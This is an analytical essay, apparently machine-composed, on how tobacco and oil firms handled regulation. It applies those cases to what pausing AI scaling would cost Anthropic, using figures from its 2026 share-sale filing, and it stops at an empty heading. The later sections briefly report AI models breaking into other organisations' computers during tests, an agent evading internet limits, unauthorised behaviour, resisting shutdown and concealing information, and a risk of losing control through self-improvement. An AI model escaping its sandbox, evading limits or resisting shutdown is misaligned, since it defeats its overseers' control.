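Smoke-free rules apply to restaurant owners, employers and airlines, so cigarette companies could influence them only by lobbying. In the 1960s most people thought of other people's smoke as an annoyance, and a non-smoker's wish for clean air seemed to count for no more than a smoker's wish for a cigarette. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes cancer, which gave legislators the traditional justification of preventing harm to others. Rabin counts 18 states and 342 municipalities that had banned smoking in restaurants by 2006, and credits small, close-knit groups that campaigned locally.

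Congress made short domestic flights smoke-free in 1988 and nearly all domestic flights soon afterwards. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) calls this the one clear public-health victory over the industry in Congress. Caroline Fichtenberg and Glantz had earlier pooled 26 workplace studies and found that employees of completely smoke-free workplaces smoked 29 per cent fewer cigarettes, partly because some had quit. The true effect could be smaller, because workplaces that banned smoking early may have had staff who were already inclined to stop. Even half the measured reduction would exceed the long-run effect of the $1 tax, at least among people with jobs.

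### Bans by year of birth and limits on nicotine

The newest laws restrict who may ever buy cigarettes. According to the UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026), the bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and permanently bans shops from selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, when the oldest people covered turn 18. The ban does not cover vapes, but Israel National News' *UK unveils 'smoke-free generation' campaign ahead of 2027 tobacco ban* (2026) reports that a separate ban on selling vapes and other nicotine products to under-18s began on 29 October 2026, and that the government plans to ban their advertising from June 2027.

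The generational ban would eventually end the legal cigarette market, but it costs manufacturers little at first. In 2036 it will still apply only to people aged 27 or younger. At the 10 per cent discount rate used earlier for oil reserves, a pound of profit lost in 2046 is worth about 15 pence today.

Later governments also have plenty of time to reverse the ban. New Zealand passed a similar one in 2022, along with a nicotine limit and a cut in tobacco shops from about 6,000 to 600. A new government repealed all of it in February 2024, before the main measures took effect. Its finance minister had said the tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. The Maldives began enforcing a generational ban in November 2025.

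In *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act*, Nixon (2026), who heads Philip Morris International's British and Irish business, called the British law a step forward in regulating tobacco and nicotine. The company sells far fewer cigarettes in Britain than Imperial or Japan Tobacco, and it sells the pouches that smokers can still switch to. However, the ban covers its heated tobacco as well as its cigarettes, so the company loses something too.

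A limit on nicotine would work much faster. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a cap of 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, compared with about 17 in a typical cigarette. It estimated that nearly 13 million more smokers would quit within a year after the cap took effect. Manufacturers would have two years after a final rule to comply, so no cigarette on sale in 2026 has had to meet the limit. Of all these measures, the cap comes closest to making cigarettes unprofitable while leaving them legal.

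### Coal plants and drilling licences

Governments have also met some of the climate movement's demands to burn less fossil fuel. Britain burned coal for about 39 per cent of its electricity in 2012. It began charging power stations extra for their carbon emissions in 2013, and coal's share had fallen to 9 per cent by 2016. Ministers announced only in late 2015 that they would close every coal plant by 2025. The last one shut in September 2024, but the charge and cheap gas had already caused most of the decline.

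Germany passed a law in 2020 to end coal power by 2038 and promised €4.35 billion to RWE and LEAG, the two companies that mine most of its lignite (brown coal). In Luders's terms, the government lowered their concession cost by paying them. Lignite output fell from about 131 million tonnes in 2019 to about 92 million in 2024, although it rose in 2021 and 2022, when gas was expensive. The European Union's carbon price and the growth of wind and solar power also reduced lignite output.

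The largest restriction on how much Shell and ExxonMobil could produce followed earthquakes at the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands, Europe's biggest. The two companies own the field's operator, whose extraction caused the earthquakes and damaged thousands of houses. Residents protested for years. Production fell from 54 billion cubic metres in 2013 to zero in October 2023, and a 2024 law made the closure permanent with about 450 billion cubic metres still underground. Burning that gas would have released roughly 0.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly 2 per cent of annual world emissions. The climate saving is smaller than that because the Dutch now import more gas. The companies have sought compensation from the state.

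Bans on new drilling licences have affected little fuel. France passed one in 2017, New Zealand in 2018 and Denmark in 2020. Together the three countries were pumping about 100,000 barrels of oil a day when they acted, roughly 0.1% of world output. Denmark's production had already fallen by about four-fifths since 2004, and its ban lets existing fields run until 2050. New Zealand repealed its ban in 2025.

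Coal laws are limited in a similar way, because the countries that burn most of the world's coal have not set an early date to stop. World coal use reached a record of about 8.8 billion tonnes in 2024. Governments seem to weigh what they would lose by conceding much as firms do, and have restricted fossil fuels most readily where the industry was small or already shrinking. The Groningen gas field is the main exception, because the damage fell on voters living above it.

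### A warning label that protected the companies

Legislatures have also passed laws that helped the industry they were regulating. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission proposed requiring health warnings in cigarette advertisements as well as on packets, and several states were considering their own warnings. The industry's lobbyists turned to Congress, which passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act in 1965. Every packet had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". In return, the Act stopped the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969 and stopped states and cities from requiring any other health warning.

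Congress extended this pre-emption in 1969, when it strengthened the label's wording but also forbade states to restrict cigarette advertising on health grounds. Glantz and colleagues argue that this blocked local action on advertising for forty years, until Congress relaxed the restriction in 2009. The label also helped the companies defend themselves against smokers who sued. Cigarette consumption per adult rose slightly in 1966, the label's first year.

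Campaigners gained something from the bargain, because the federal label reached smokers in tobacco-growing states, which would probably never have required a warning themselves. Glantz and colleagues assume that states and cities would have gone much further without the bargain, but nobody can check that.

### Free airtime against smoking

The companies' support for a ban on their own television commercials looks more surprising. At the time, a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule called the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to air both sides of controversial public issues. In late 1966 the lawyer John Banzhaf asked a New York television station for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. The station refused, saying that its news and other programmes already covered the health risks, and Banzhaf complained to the FCC.

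In June 1967 the FCC told the station that those programmes could not offset five to ten minutes of cigarette commercials a day. According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the FCC rejected Banzhaf's request for equal time but ordered the station to give the other side "a significant amount of time" each week. Broadcasters asked the FCC to reconsider, but it upheld its decision that September in *Applicability of the Fairness Doctrine to Cigarette Advertising* (1967), and a federal appeals court agreed in November 1968. Stations across the country had to run anti-smoking messages free of charge, some of them in the most popular hours.

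According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, cigarette consumption per person aged 14 and over fell by an average of 1.6 per cent a year from 1964 to 1970. It fell by 2.6 per cent a year in the last three of those years, when the messages ran, which implies a fall of less than 1 per cent a year before them. The messages may not have caused the faster decline, since many states also raised cigarette taxes in the late 1960s. But the companies took it seriously, and responded to the shrinking market by advertising even harder against each other.

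No cigarette company could afford to stop running commercials alone. Suppose two companies each spend $20 million a year on commercials that mostly lure smokers from the other. If one stops, it saves $20 million but loses, say, $30 million in profit to its rival. If both stop, each saves $20 million and keeps its customers. Stations would also no longer have to run anti-smoking messages, because the Fairness Doctrine required those only while the stations ran cigarette commercials. A ban on the commercials would let every company stop at once and remove the legal basis for the anti-smoking messages.

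The companies were also about to lose control of when their broadcast advertising would end. In February 1969 the FCC proposed banning cigarette commercials from radio and television, and the 1965 Act's restraint on the Federal Trade Commission was due to expire that summer. In July the industry told a Senate committee that it would take its commercials off the air, and asked for an antitrust exemption so that the companies could act together. Congress banned the commercials instead. President Richard Nixon signed the law in April 1970, and it took effect on 2 January 1971, which let the companies advertise during the New Year's Day football games. Radio stations, which lost the revenue, sued unsuccessfully to overturn the ban.

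Most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared along with the cigarette commercials. Cigarette companies' spending on advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Consumption per adult, which had been falling, rose from 3,985 cigarettes in 1970 to 4,148 in 1973.

Sceptics quoted by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy doubted at the time that advertising bans reduce sales, citing figures from other countries. The American case is a poor test of that claim, because Congress in effect removed advertisements for and against smoking at once. It does count against the hypothesis, because after campaigners won a conduct demand by law, the industry sold more cigarettes and spent less on selling them.

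### Philip Morris and the FDA

In 1996 the FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. Philip Morris and the other manufacturers sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if the existing law covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe, which Congress had plainly never intended.

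Philip Morris was preparing to support a different kind of FDA authority. In a 1998 legal paper quoted by Glantz and colleagues, the company favoured "reasonable" regulation that let adults accept the inherent risks of smoking and left the government to inform them of those risks. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of* cites a 1999 presentation in which Philip Morris staff called it "desirable to work with regulators" on the science of less harmful products. The company backed a bill that the House rejected in 2004, and a later version became the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009.

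The Act lets the FDA order cuts to the nicotine in cigarettes, but forbids it to order nicotine removed entirely or to ban cigarettes. It outlawed flavours such as strawberry and chocolate but not menthol. Products on the market in February 2007 could stay, while newer ones generally needed permission. The FDA must refuse a new product unless its maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", a test the appeals judge Jerry Smith (2026) restated in August. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill, and critics called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act because limits on advertising and new products tend to preserve the market leader's share.

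McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched the company's internal documents to learn why it wanted regulation. They found that it mainly hoped to repair its poor reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. They warned that regulation might also suggest that its products were becoming safer and help protect it in court. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation enhance its image* (2005) reports that in the company's market research, 63 per cent of the public thought FDA regulation would make people believe that cigarettes can be safe.

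Most of these authors come from the tobacco-control movement, and Glantz and his co-authors were arguing against the Act. But their account of what the company wanted relies on its own documents, which are better evidence than its public statements. It is less clear whether the company got what it wanted, since its share of the American cigarette market has fallen from about 49 to 45 per cent.

The approval rule has hurt Altria as well as its smaller rivals. In September 2026 two Altria subsidiaries that make nicotine pouches and vapes sued the FDA over the rule that governs applications. According to Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), the Act gives the agency 180 days to decide, but some of the subsidiaries' applications have waited more than 2,270 days. Meanwhile, foreign manufacturers sell large quantities of unauthorised vapes without applying at all. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In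 On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports that Reynolds's subsidiaries want to join the suit. On 28 September the FDA (2026) said it was reviewing its experience with the rule.

The Altria companies say they want rigorous review before sale and object only to the delay, which is at least consistent with what Philip Morris said before 2009. A barrier to new products protects an established firm if regulators enforce it and the firm does not need new products itself. Regulators are not now enforcing this barrier, and Altria now needs new products.

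Some of the Act's other provisions have achieved little. Congress required graphic warnings on cigarette packets in 2009. Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 an appeals court kept the FDA's warnings off American packets while a lawsuit brought by Reynolds continues.

### Oil companies and the carbon tax

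Several large oil companies have asked governments to tax carbon. In 2015 the heads of BP, Shell, Total and three other European companies wrote to the organisers of the Paris climate conference to call for a price on emissions. Two years later ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Total helped found the Climate Leadership Council, which proposed an American carbon tax starting at $40 a tonne, with the revenue returned to households in equal payments.

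A carbon tax of $40 a tonne would cost an oil company less than it seems. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the tax would add 36 cents to the price of a gallon, whichever company sold it. Drivers would pay most of it, as smokers paid for the 1998 settlement. A coal power station emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity and a gas one about 0.4 tonnes, so the tax on a megawatt-hour would be $40 for coal and $16 for gas. That difference would favour the big oil companies, which sell a lot of gas and almost no coal.

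The council's first plan also offered companies legal protection. In exchange for the tax, Congress would have dropped much of the federal regulation of carbon emissions and barred lawsuits over past emissions, like the one Boulder later brought. The council removed the lawsuit provision in 2019.

A carbon tax was also unlikely to pass. In 2021 reporters for Greenpeace, posing as recruiters, secretly filmed Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist, saying that nobody was going to propose such a tax and that supporting it gave the company "a talking point". Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, said McCoy's remarks did not represent the company's position. The Climate Leadership Council suspended Exxon's membership.

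### Why a firm asks for a rule

Firms that ask for regulation, as some AI developers now do, may want to bind their rivals, keep out newcomers, avoid something worse, or fix a problem they sincerely think needs a law. These motives can coexist, but each would lead a firm to behave slightly differently.

| Motive | What the firm should do | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| **Bind rivals** | Make the change willingly once everyone must | Television commercials, 1969 |
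| **Shut out newcomers** | Want costly approval rules that smaller firms oppose | Philip Morris and the FDA |
| **Head off worse** | Ask for protection from other laws or lawsuits, and lose interest when the threat passes | Warning labels, 1965 |
| **Sincere belief** | Back a particular rule that costs it money, even when no threat is near | BP in Washington State, in part |

Timing can help show when a firm is asking for a rule to head off something worse. ExxonMobil's chief executive first endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009, days before Barack Obama took office promising a cap on emissions, which the company liked less. The American Petroleum Institute endorsed carbon pricing in March 2021, two months into Joe Biden's presidency. The cigarette companies offered to give up television advertising five months after the FCC's proposal. This timing doesn't prove the firms were insincere,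 because people also think harder about a problem when a law is coming. But a firm that believed in the rule would also have reason to ask for it when no law was coming.

Internal documents can reveal more about why a firm asked for regulation than the timing of its request can. Lawsuits forced Philip Morris to hand over its planning papers, which show that the company was thinking about its reputation and liability. Most oil companies' papers on the carbon tax remain private, and one lobbyist's remarks to people he thought were recruiters are weaker evidence.

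A vote on a specific law is the best public test of a firm's support for regulation, because the firm must say whether it wants that rule at that price. In 2018 Washington State voters rejected a carbon fee starting at $15 a tonne. BP, which supported carbon pricing in general, spent about $13 million to defeat the measure, saying it exempted too many large polluters. That objection could have been an excuse, but in 2021 BP backed a state law that capped emissions and made companies buy permits, including for the fuel they sold to drivers. The law gave refineries most of the permits for their own emissions for free.

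## What a limit on scaling would cost an AI developer

Philip Morris's internal plans came out through lawsuits, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published much about its own plans in October 2026 because American law requires a company to describe its finances and risks before it first sells shares to the public. It added newer figures in November, and on 18 November it announced a price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), which values the company at about $1.1 trillion.

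The financial figures in Anthropic's prospectus are more reliable than the warnings. Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to protect the company from shareholders who later lose money, so it covers remote dangers as well as likely ones. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

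### Is the next model a core product?

Anthropic tells investors that "substantially all of our revenue" comes from AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Altria gets 88 per cent of its revenue from cigarettes and cigars. Anthropic's sales rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including about $17 billion in the third quarter, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

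A limit on scaling would stop only the next Claude, so the cost to the company depends on how much of its income comes from replacing its models. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. But customers move to a better model when one appears at a similar price, and most of them would probably have kept using the old one if nothing better had come along. The figure therefore shows how fast customers switch, but it is a poor guide to how much revenue the company would lose if it stopped releasing models.

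The summer of 2026 is a better guide. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 per cent in the second quarter and 45 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though he notes that the season may have contributed. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still rose by more than $5 billion during the slowdown, so falling behind seems to have slowed its growth without reducing its sales.

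Anthropic's customers could leave quickly, however. Most pay for what they use, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest bring in about a quarter of revenue and could cut their spending. Many of the biggest have no long contract, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Dagens PS, citing Reuters, adds that Anthropic said in a draft of the prospectus that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue.

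Investors are paying mainly for expected growth. Dagens PS reports that in September, Anthropic's owners hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion, based on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. Annualized third-quarter sales are $68 billion. The final price was about half what the owners had hoped for, but it is still 16 times annualized sales, which makes sense only if sales keep growing fast. Anthropic's core product is therefore Claude as a whole when measured by revenue, and largely the next model when measured by value. The unreleased drugs that German companies gave up in the 1980s were not core products by either measure.

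### Bills that assume growth

Anthropic has also agreed to buy far more computing power than it could pay for at its present size. The amended filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, more than Anthropic would make in sales in a year at its third-quarter pace. CNN Chile puts the amount due by the end of 2030 at $447.5 billion, or about $105 billion a year. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* adds another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under contracts that don't fix an amount.

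Anthropic could not easily get out of these contracts. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, citing Reuters, reports that for about 80 per cent of an earlier total of $518 billion, Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. An oil company that has drilled a well has a similar reason to keep pumping, although, unlike Anthropic, it has already spent the money.

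Anthropic has enough cash to survive a pause of some months. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The share sale should bring in about $79 billion more before fees, and the company planned to raise a further $26 billion from business partners. A cap lasting several years would be harder to survive, because Anthropic would have to pay for computing that it had ordered for a much bigger business. It could rent the spare capacity to other AI companies, but only if they were still training. An industry-wide cap would protect Anthropic from its rivals but leave few customers for that capacity.

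### Six weeks late

Anthropic has told investors that it delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month, so that it could better protect the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) against theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports its warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A rough estimate of what a six-week delay would cost has three parts:

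*cost of delay = sales the new model would have added + computing left idle + sales lost to rivals*

The third quarter's revenue comes to $1.3 billion a week, or $7.8 billion in six weeks. The computing bill was $18.8 billion for the first nine months and, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, $8.95 billion for the first half. That leaves $9.9 billion for the third quarter, or $4.6 billion in six weeks. The estimate assumes that sales would otherwise stay at their third-quarter level and that starting training six weeks late delays the release by six weeks. If sales had doubled by then, the first and third parts of the estimate would double too.

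Nobody knows how much revenue an unbuilt model would have earned. In the low case, most growth comes from new customers and new uses, so the model adds 10 per cent to revenue. In the high case, it adds 45 per cent from the day of its release, which matches the growth of the whole business in the third quarter.

For computing, the low case assumes that pretraining uses 10 per cent of Anthropic's capacity and that all of it can be put to other uses. This is plausible because Anthropic runs its chips as one pool and, as Willison (2026) notes, both trains and serves Claude on four families of chips. The company was also short of capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that spending on short-term computing turned a second-quarter profit into a loss. Short-term computing costs much more than computing under long contracts, and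 chips freed from pretraining could replace some of it. The high case assumes that pretraining uses 30 per cent of capacity and that all of it stands idle, which might happen if the company paused because the data centre was not secure.

The low case assumes that no customers leave. The high case assumes that the developer loses a tenth of its revenue to rivals for six months, as it would if two of its five largest customers stopped buying.

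| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales the new model would have added** | 10 per cent for six weeks: $0.8 billion | 45 per cent for six weeks: $3.5 billion |
| **Computing left idle** | none | 30 per cent for six weeks: $1.4 billion |
| **Sales lost to rivals** | none | 10 per cent for 26 weeks: $3.4 billion |
| **Total** | $0.8 billion | $8.3 billion |
| **Share of a year's sales** | 1 per cent | 12 per cent |

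Most of the lost sales would be lost profit, since Anthropic must pay for most of its computing anyway. But the true cost could be lower than the low case. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Anthropic cannot sell services it lacks the computing to run. If customers were waiting for capacity, chips moved out of training would bring in sales at once, though Anthropic would need those chips back six weeks later.

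If Altria alone cut its cigarette volume by a tenth, it would lose $1.65 billion, about 8 per cent of its cigarette and cigar revenue, and the loss would probably recur every year. Anthropic would lose money once from a single delay, and even in the high case the loss would be only about 6 per cent of the money it held in September.

If its rivals also delayed by six weeks, Anthropic would lose no customers to them, and the high case would fall to $4.9 billion. That helps explain the company's position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that developers must improve their models more slowly. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will unilaterally let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does.

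Shareholders would instead measure the cost by the fall in the company's value. If every future profit arrived six weeks late, and investors discounted later profit at 10 per cent a year, the company would be worth about 1 per cent less, or $12 billion. A year's delay would reduce its value by 9 per cent, or about $100 billion. Both estimates assume that no rival overtook the company during the delay.

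### When AI builds the next model

These estimates also assume that research continues at its present speed. In a passage quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

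If AI made research four times as fast, a rival that kept working through Anthropic's six-week pause would make as much progress in those six weeks as it now makes in 24. The high case above would then be far too low. A company that expects such a speedup will value each week more as the speedup approaches.

Anthropic also thinks this is where the danger is greatest. In *When AI builds itself*, it accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk that humans lose control of AI. In its prospectus, it warns that using AI in its own research may cause capabilities "to advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's call to slow down, it said the call mostly concerned models that can fully automate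 AI research. Dagens PS reports that Anthropic expects companies to be able to train such models soon. Anthropic therefore wants the industry to slow down at the point where Anthropic would lose the most by slowing down alone.

### Differences from cigarettes and oil

Marlboro has sold for decades with few changes, but an AI model loses value quickly. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. It also cites Morningstar data showing that the price of having AI process text has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024. A company that stopped scaling on its own would, within months, face rivals offering equally good models for much less.

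Short leads also make it easier for a developer to win back customers. A business that pays for AI by use can return when a better model appears, while a smoker who changes brand may never come back. Many businesses already use several suppliers. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. The six months of lost customers in the high case therefore look pessimistic, at least while research continues at its present speed.

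The cigarette industry as a whole can make more money by selling a tenth fewer cigarettes, but AI companies probably cannot gain by selling less. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks that even a 90 per cent price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing as fast as it does now. Usage would have to rise tenfold to make up for such a cut. If buyers respond that strongly to price, an industry that held back supply to keep prices up would earn less. But better models and new customers also increase usage, so Khan's remark is only weak evidence of how buyers respond to price.

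An industry-wide pause would also save developers money, because part of what each spends on training goes to matching its rivals, as much of the cigarette companies' spending on television commercials did. The saving would be smaller for AI, because better models also bring in new customers and Anthropic has already promised to pay for much of its computing.

Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the document it uses to sell its shares, and says that some of its own staff share the worry. Cigarette makers denied for decades that their product killed people, and smokers' lawyers had to search for years to find statements as frank as Anthropic's. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the AI industry's warnings might be public relations before the share sales, according to Dagens PS. The warning may also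 help Anthropic in court, since shareholders who bought after reading it would struggle to claim that they weren't warned.

An AI disaster would hurt the developer as well as the public. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could not cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that fears its own model therefore has a reason to delay even without protests. Luders's disruption cost leaves this out, because it covers only what a movement does to a firm that refuses its demands. Cigarette makers never had this reason to delay, since their product harmed customers slowly and they could go on selling it.

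Anthropic's legal form also gives its managers more freedom to accept a loss than BP's had. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its seven founders jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. An investor such as Elliott Management, which pressed BP to change course, could not outvote the founders on those matters. It could still sell its shares, which would matter because Anthropic may need to raise more money for computing.

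### Companies with other businesses

Google, Meta and Microsoft would lose a smaller share of their income than Anthropic or OpenAI. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising. Meta took in about $200 billion, nearly all from advertising, and Microsoft sells office software and cloud computing. Releasing a model six weeks late would barely affect their revenue. Luders's grid therefore predicts that they would concede more readily under equal pressure, as CVS stopped selling tobacco when Altria could not.

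Their conduct does not fit that prediction well. The companies that reported pausing training in 2026 were Anthropic and OpenAI, the two that depend most on their models. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever, and Yeni Şafak reports that Google and Meta were looking for money to build more data centres.

One explanation is that AI protects their main businesses. If people ask a rival's chatbot instead of Google, Google loses searches and the advertising shown with them. Hoechst may have persisted with engineered insulin for a similar reason. If this explanation is right, Google's concession cost should include some of its advertising revenue, which is many times what it earns from AI models.

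Google and Microsoft also earn money from other companies' scaling. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud and $44.9 billion on Microsoft's over the next seven to ten years. Google would receive $11 billion to $16 billion a year, or roughly 3 to 4 per cent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. Google has also committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, resell Claude and also compete with Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped scaling, Google would face less competition, but it would also lose a large customer and some of the value of its stake.

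The comparison is also a poor test because the companies' circumstances differed. Anthropic and OpenAI paused after their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, which gave them an urgent reason to stop. Anthropic also had to tell investors about a delay that might affect the value of its shares. For a company of Google's size, a month's delay to one model may be too small to report, so some delays there could have gone unnoticed.

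### Sorting the demands on AI developers

Campaigners, researchers and politicians ask AI developers for many things in the name of safety, and most of them would not reduce scaling. The main ones sort as follows, with costs for a company like Anthropic:

| Demand | Kind | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclose risks and accidents** | Conduct | embarrassment, and some help to rivals |
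| **Test models before release** | Conduct | staff and computing, and a delay if the tests take long |
| **Admit outside evaluators** | Conduct | less secrecy and less control over bad news |
| **Add safeguards** | Design | customers whom the model refuses, and computing for safety research |
| **Delay the next model** | Volume, for a time | $0.8 billion to $8.3 billion for six weeks, if it acts alone |
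| **Cap capabilities** | Volume | most future growth, while it still owes money for computing |
| **Halt training** | Volume | the same, sooner |

A capability cap would restrict what developers can earn from each new model, because they sell capability. It resembles a design demand such as the FDA's proposed nicotine limit for cigarettes, in that both limit a property of the product. A cap set well above the best current model would cost developers little for a year or two, but one set at today's level would amount to a halt in capability scaling.

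Safeguards are also expensive. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* reports that Anthropic earlier said 6 per cent of its computing goes to safety work. If that share held in the third quarter, the safety work cost about $590 million, or $2.4 billion a year, three times the low estimate for a six-week delay. Anthropic also sells its Mythos models only to organisations it has vetted, so it must lose some customers.

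A limit on how customers may use a model can also cost sales. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company is still fighting the label in court. Anthropic accepted a loss over how its models may be used, but it has kept nearly all its business customers, which helps make up for it.

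Testing is the demand most likely to turn into a limit on scaling. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic admitted AI-built models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Suppose a model takes eight weeks to test properly, and AI systems can build its successor in four. A developer that had promised to finish testing each model before training the next could then release one every twelve weeks instead of every four, or a third as many.

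## What AI developers have held back, and why

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no laboratory did. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, four months after the letter. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, correcting an early draft of the letter that had claimed it was. About a year later, OpenAI began training its next flagship model.

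In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training if a model's capabilities crossed a set threshold before the company had safeguards to match. It never announced a pause under this policy, and in February 2026 it removed the pledge. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". BP dropped its output target for a similar reason, when keeping it came to look more expensive than it had at first.

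### The record

Developers held back more in the nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge than in the three years before. The table includes only voluntary steps, so it leaves out an order of 12 June 2026 in which, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the federal government made Anthropic suspend its two most powerful models.

| Date and firm | What it held back or promised | Stated reason | Who had asked | Could outsiders check? | Reversed? |
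|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sept 2023, Anthropic** | To stop training if safeguards fell behind | Catastrophic risk | The pause letter, which wanted more | Partly | Yes, February 2026 |
| **Feb–June 2026, Anthropic** | General release of Claude Mythos | Too risky for the public | No known campaign | Yes | Ended after four months |
| **June 2026, Anthropic** | To pause if rivals verifiably did | AI that improves itself | Stop the AI Race, in similar terms | Nothing to check yet | In doubt since November |
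| **Summer 2026, Anthropic** | Some security tests and training | Break-ins by its models | Protesters, who wanted a general halt | No | Temporary |
| **Aug 2026, OpenAI** | Some training for two weeks, its largest run for longer | A break-in by its agents | Protesters, who wanted a general halt | No | Training resumed |
| **Sept 2026, OpenAI** | Training and tests with software tools, for its best models | An agent evaded internet limits | Protesters, who wanted a general halt | No | Until OpenAI trusts its safeguards |
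| **Sept 2026, OpenAI** | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Its own researchers | Yes | None reported |
| **Sept 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI** | Access for outside evaluators | Independent checks | Amodei proposed it | Partly | Access narrower than promised |
| **Sept 2026, six firms** | White House accord on controls and audits | Safety | The White House | Only through auditors | No |
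| **Nov 2026, Anthropic** | Pretraining, for at least six weeks | Security and alignment | Protesters, who wanted a general halt | Not the dates | Due to end in January |
| **Nov 2026, Anthropic** | Using new models to build successors, for 14 days | Time to study them | No known campaign | No | An experiment |

### A finished model and a conditional offer

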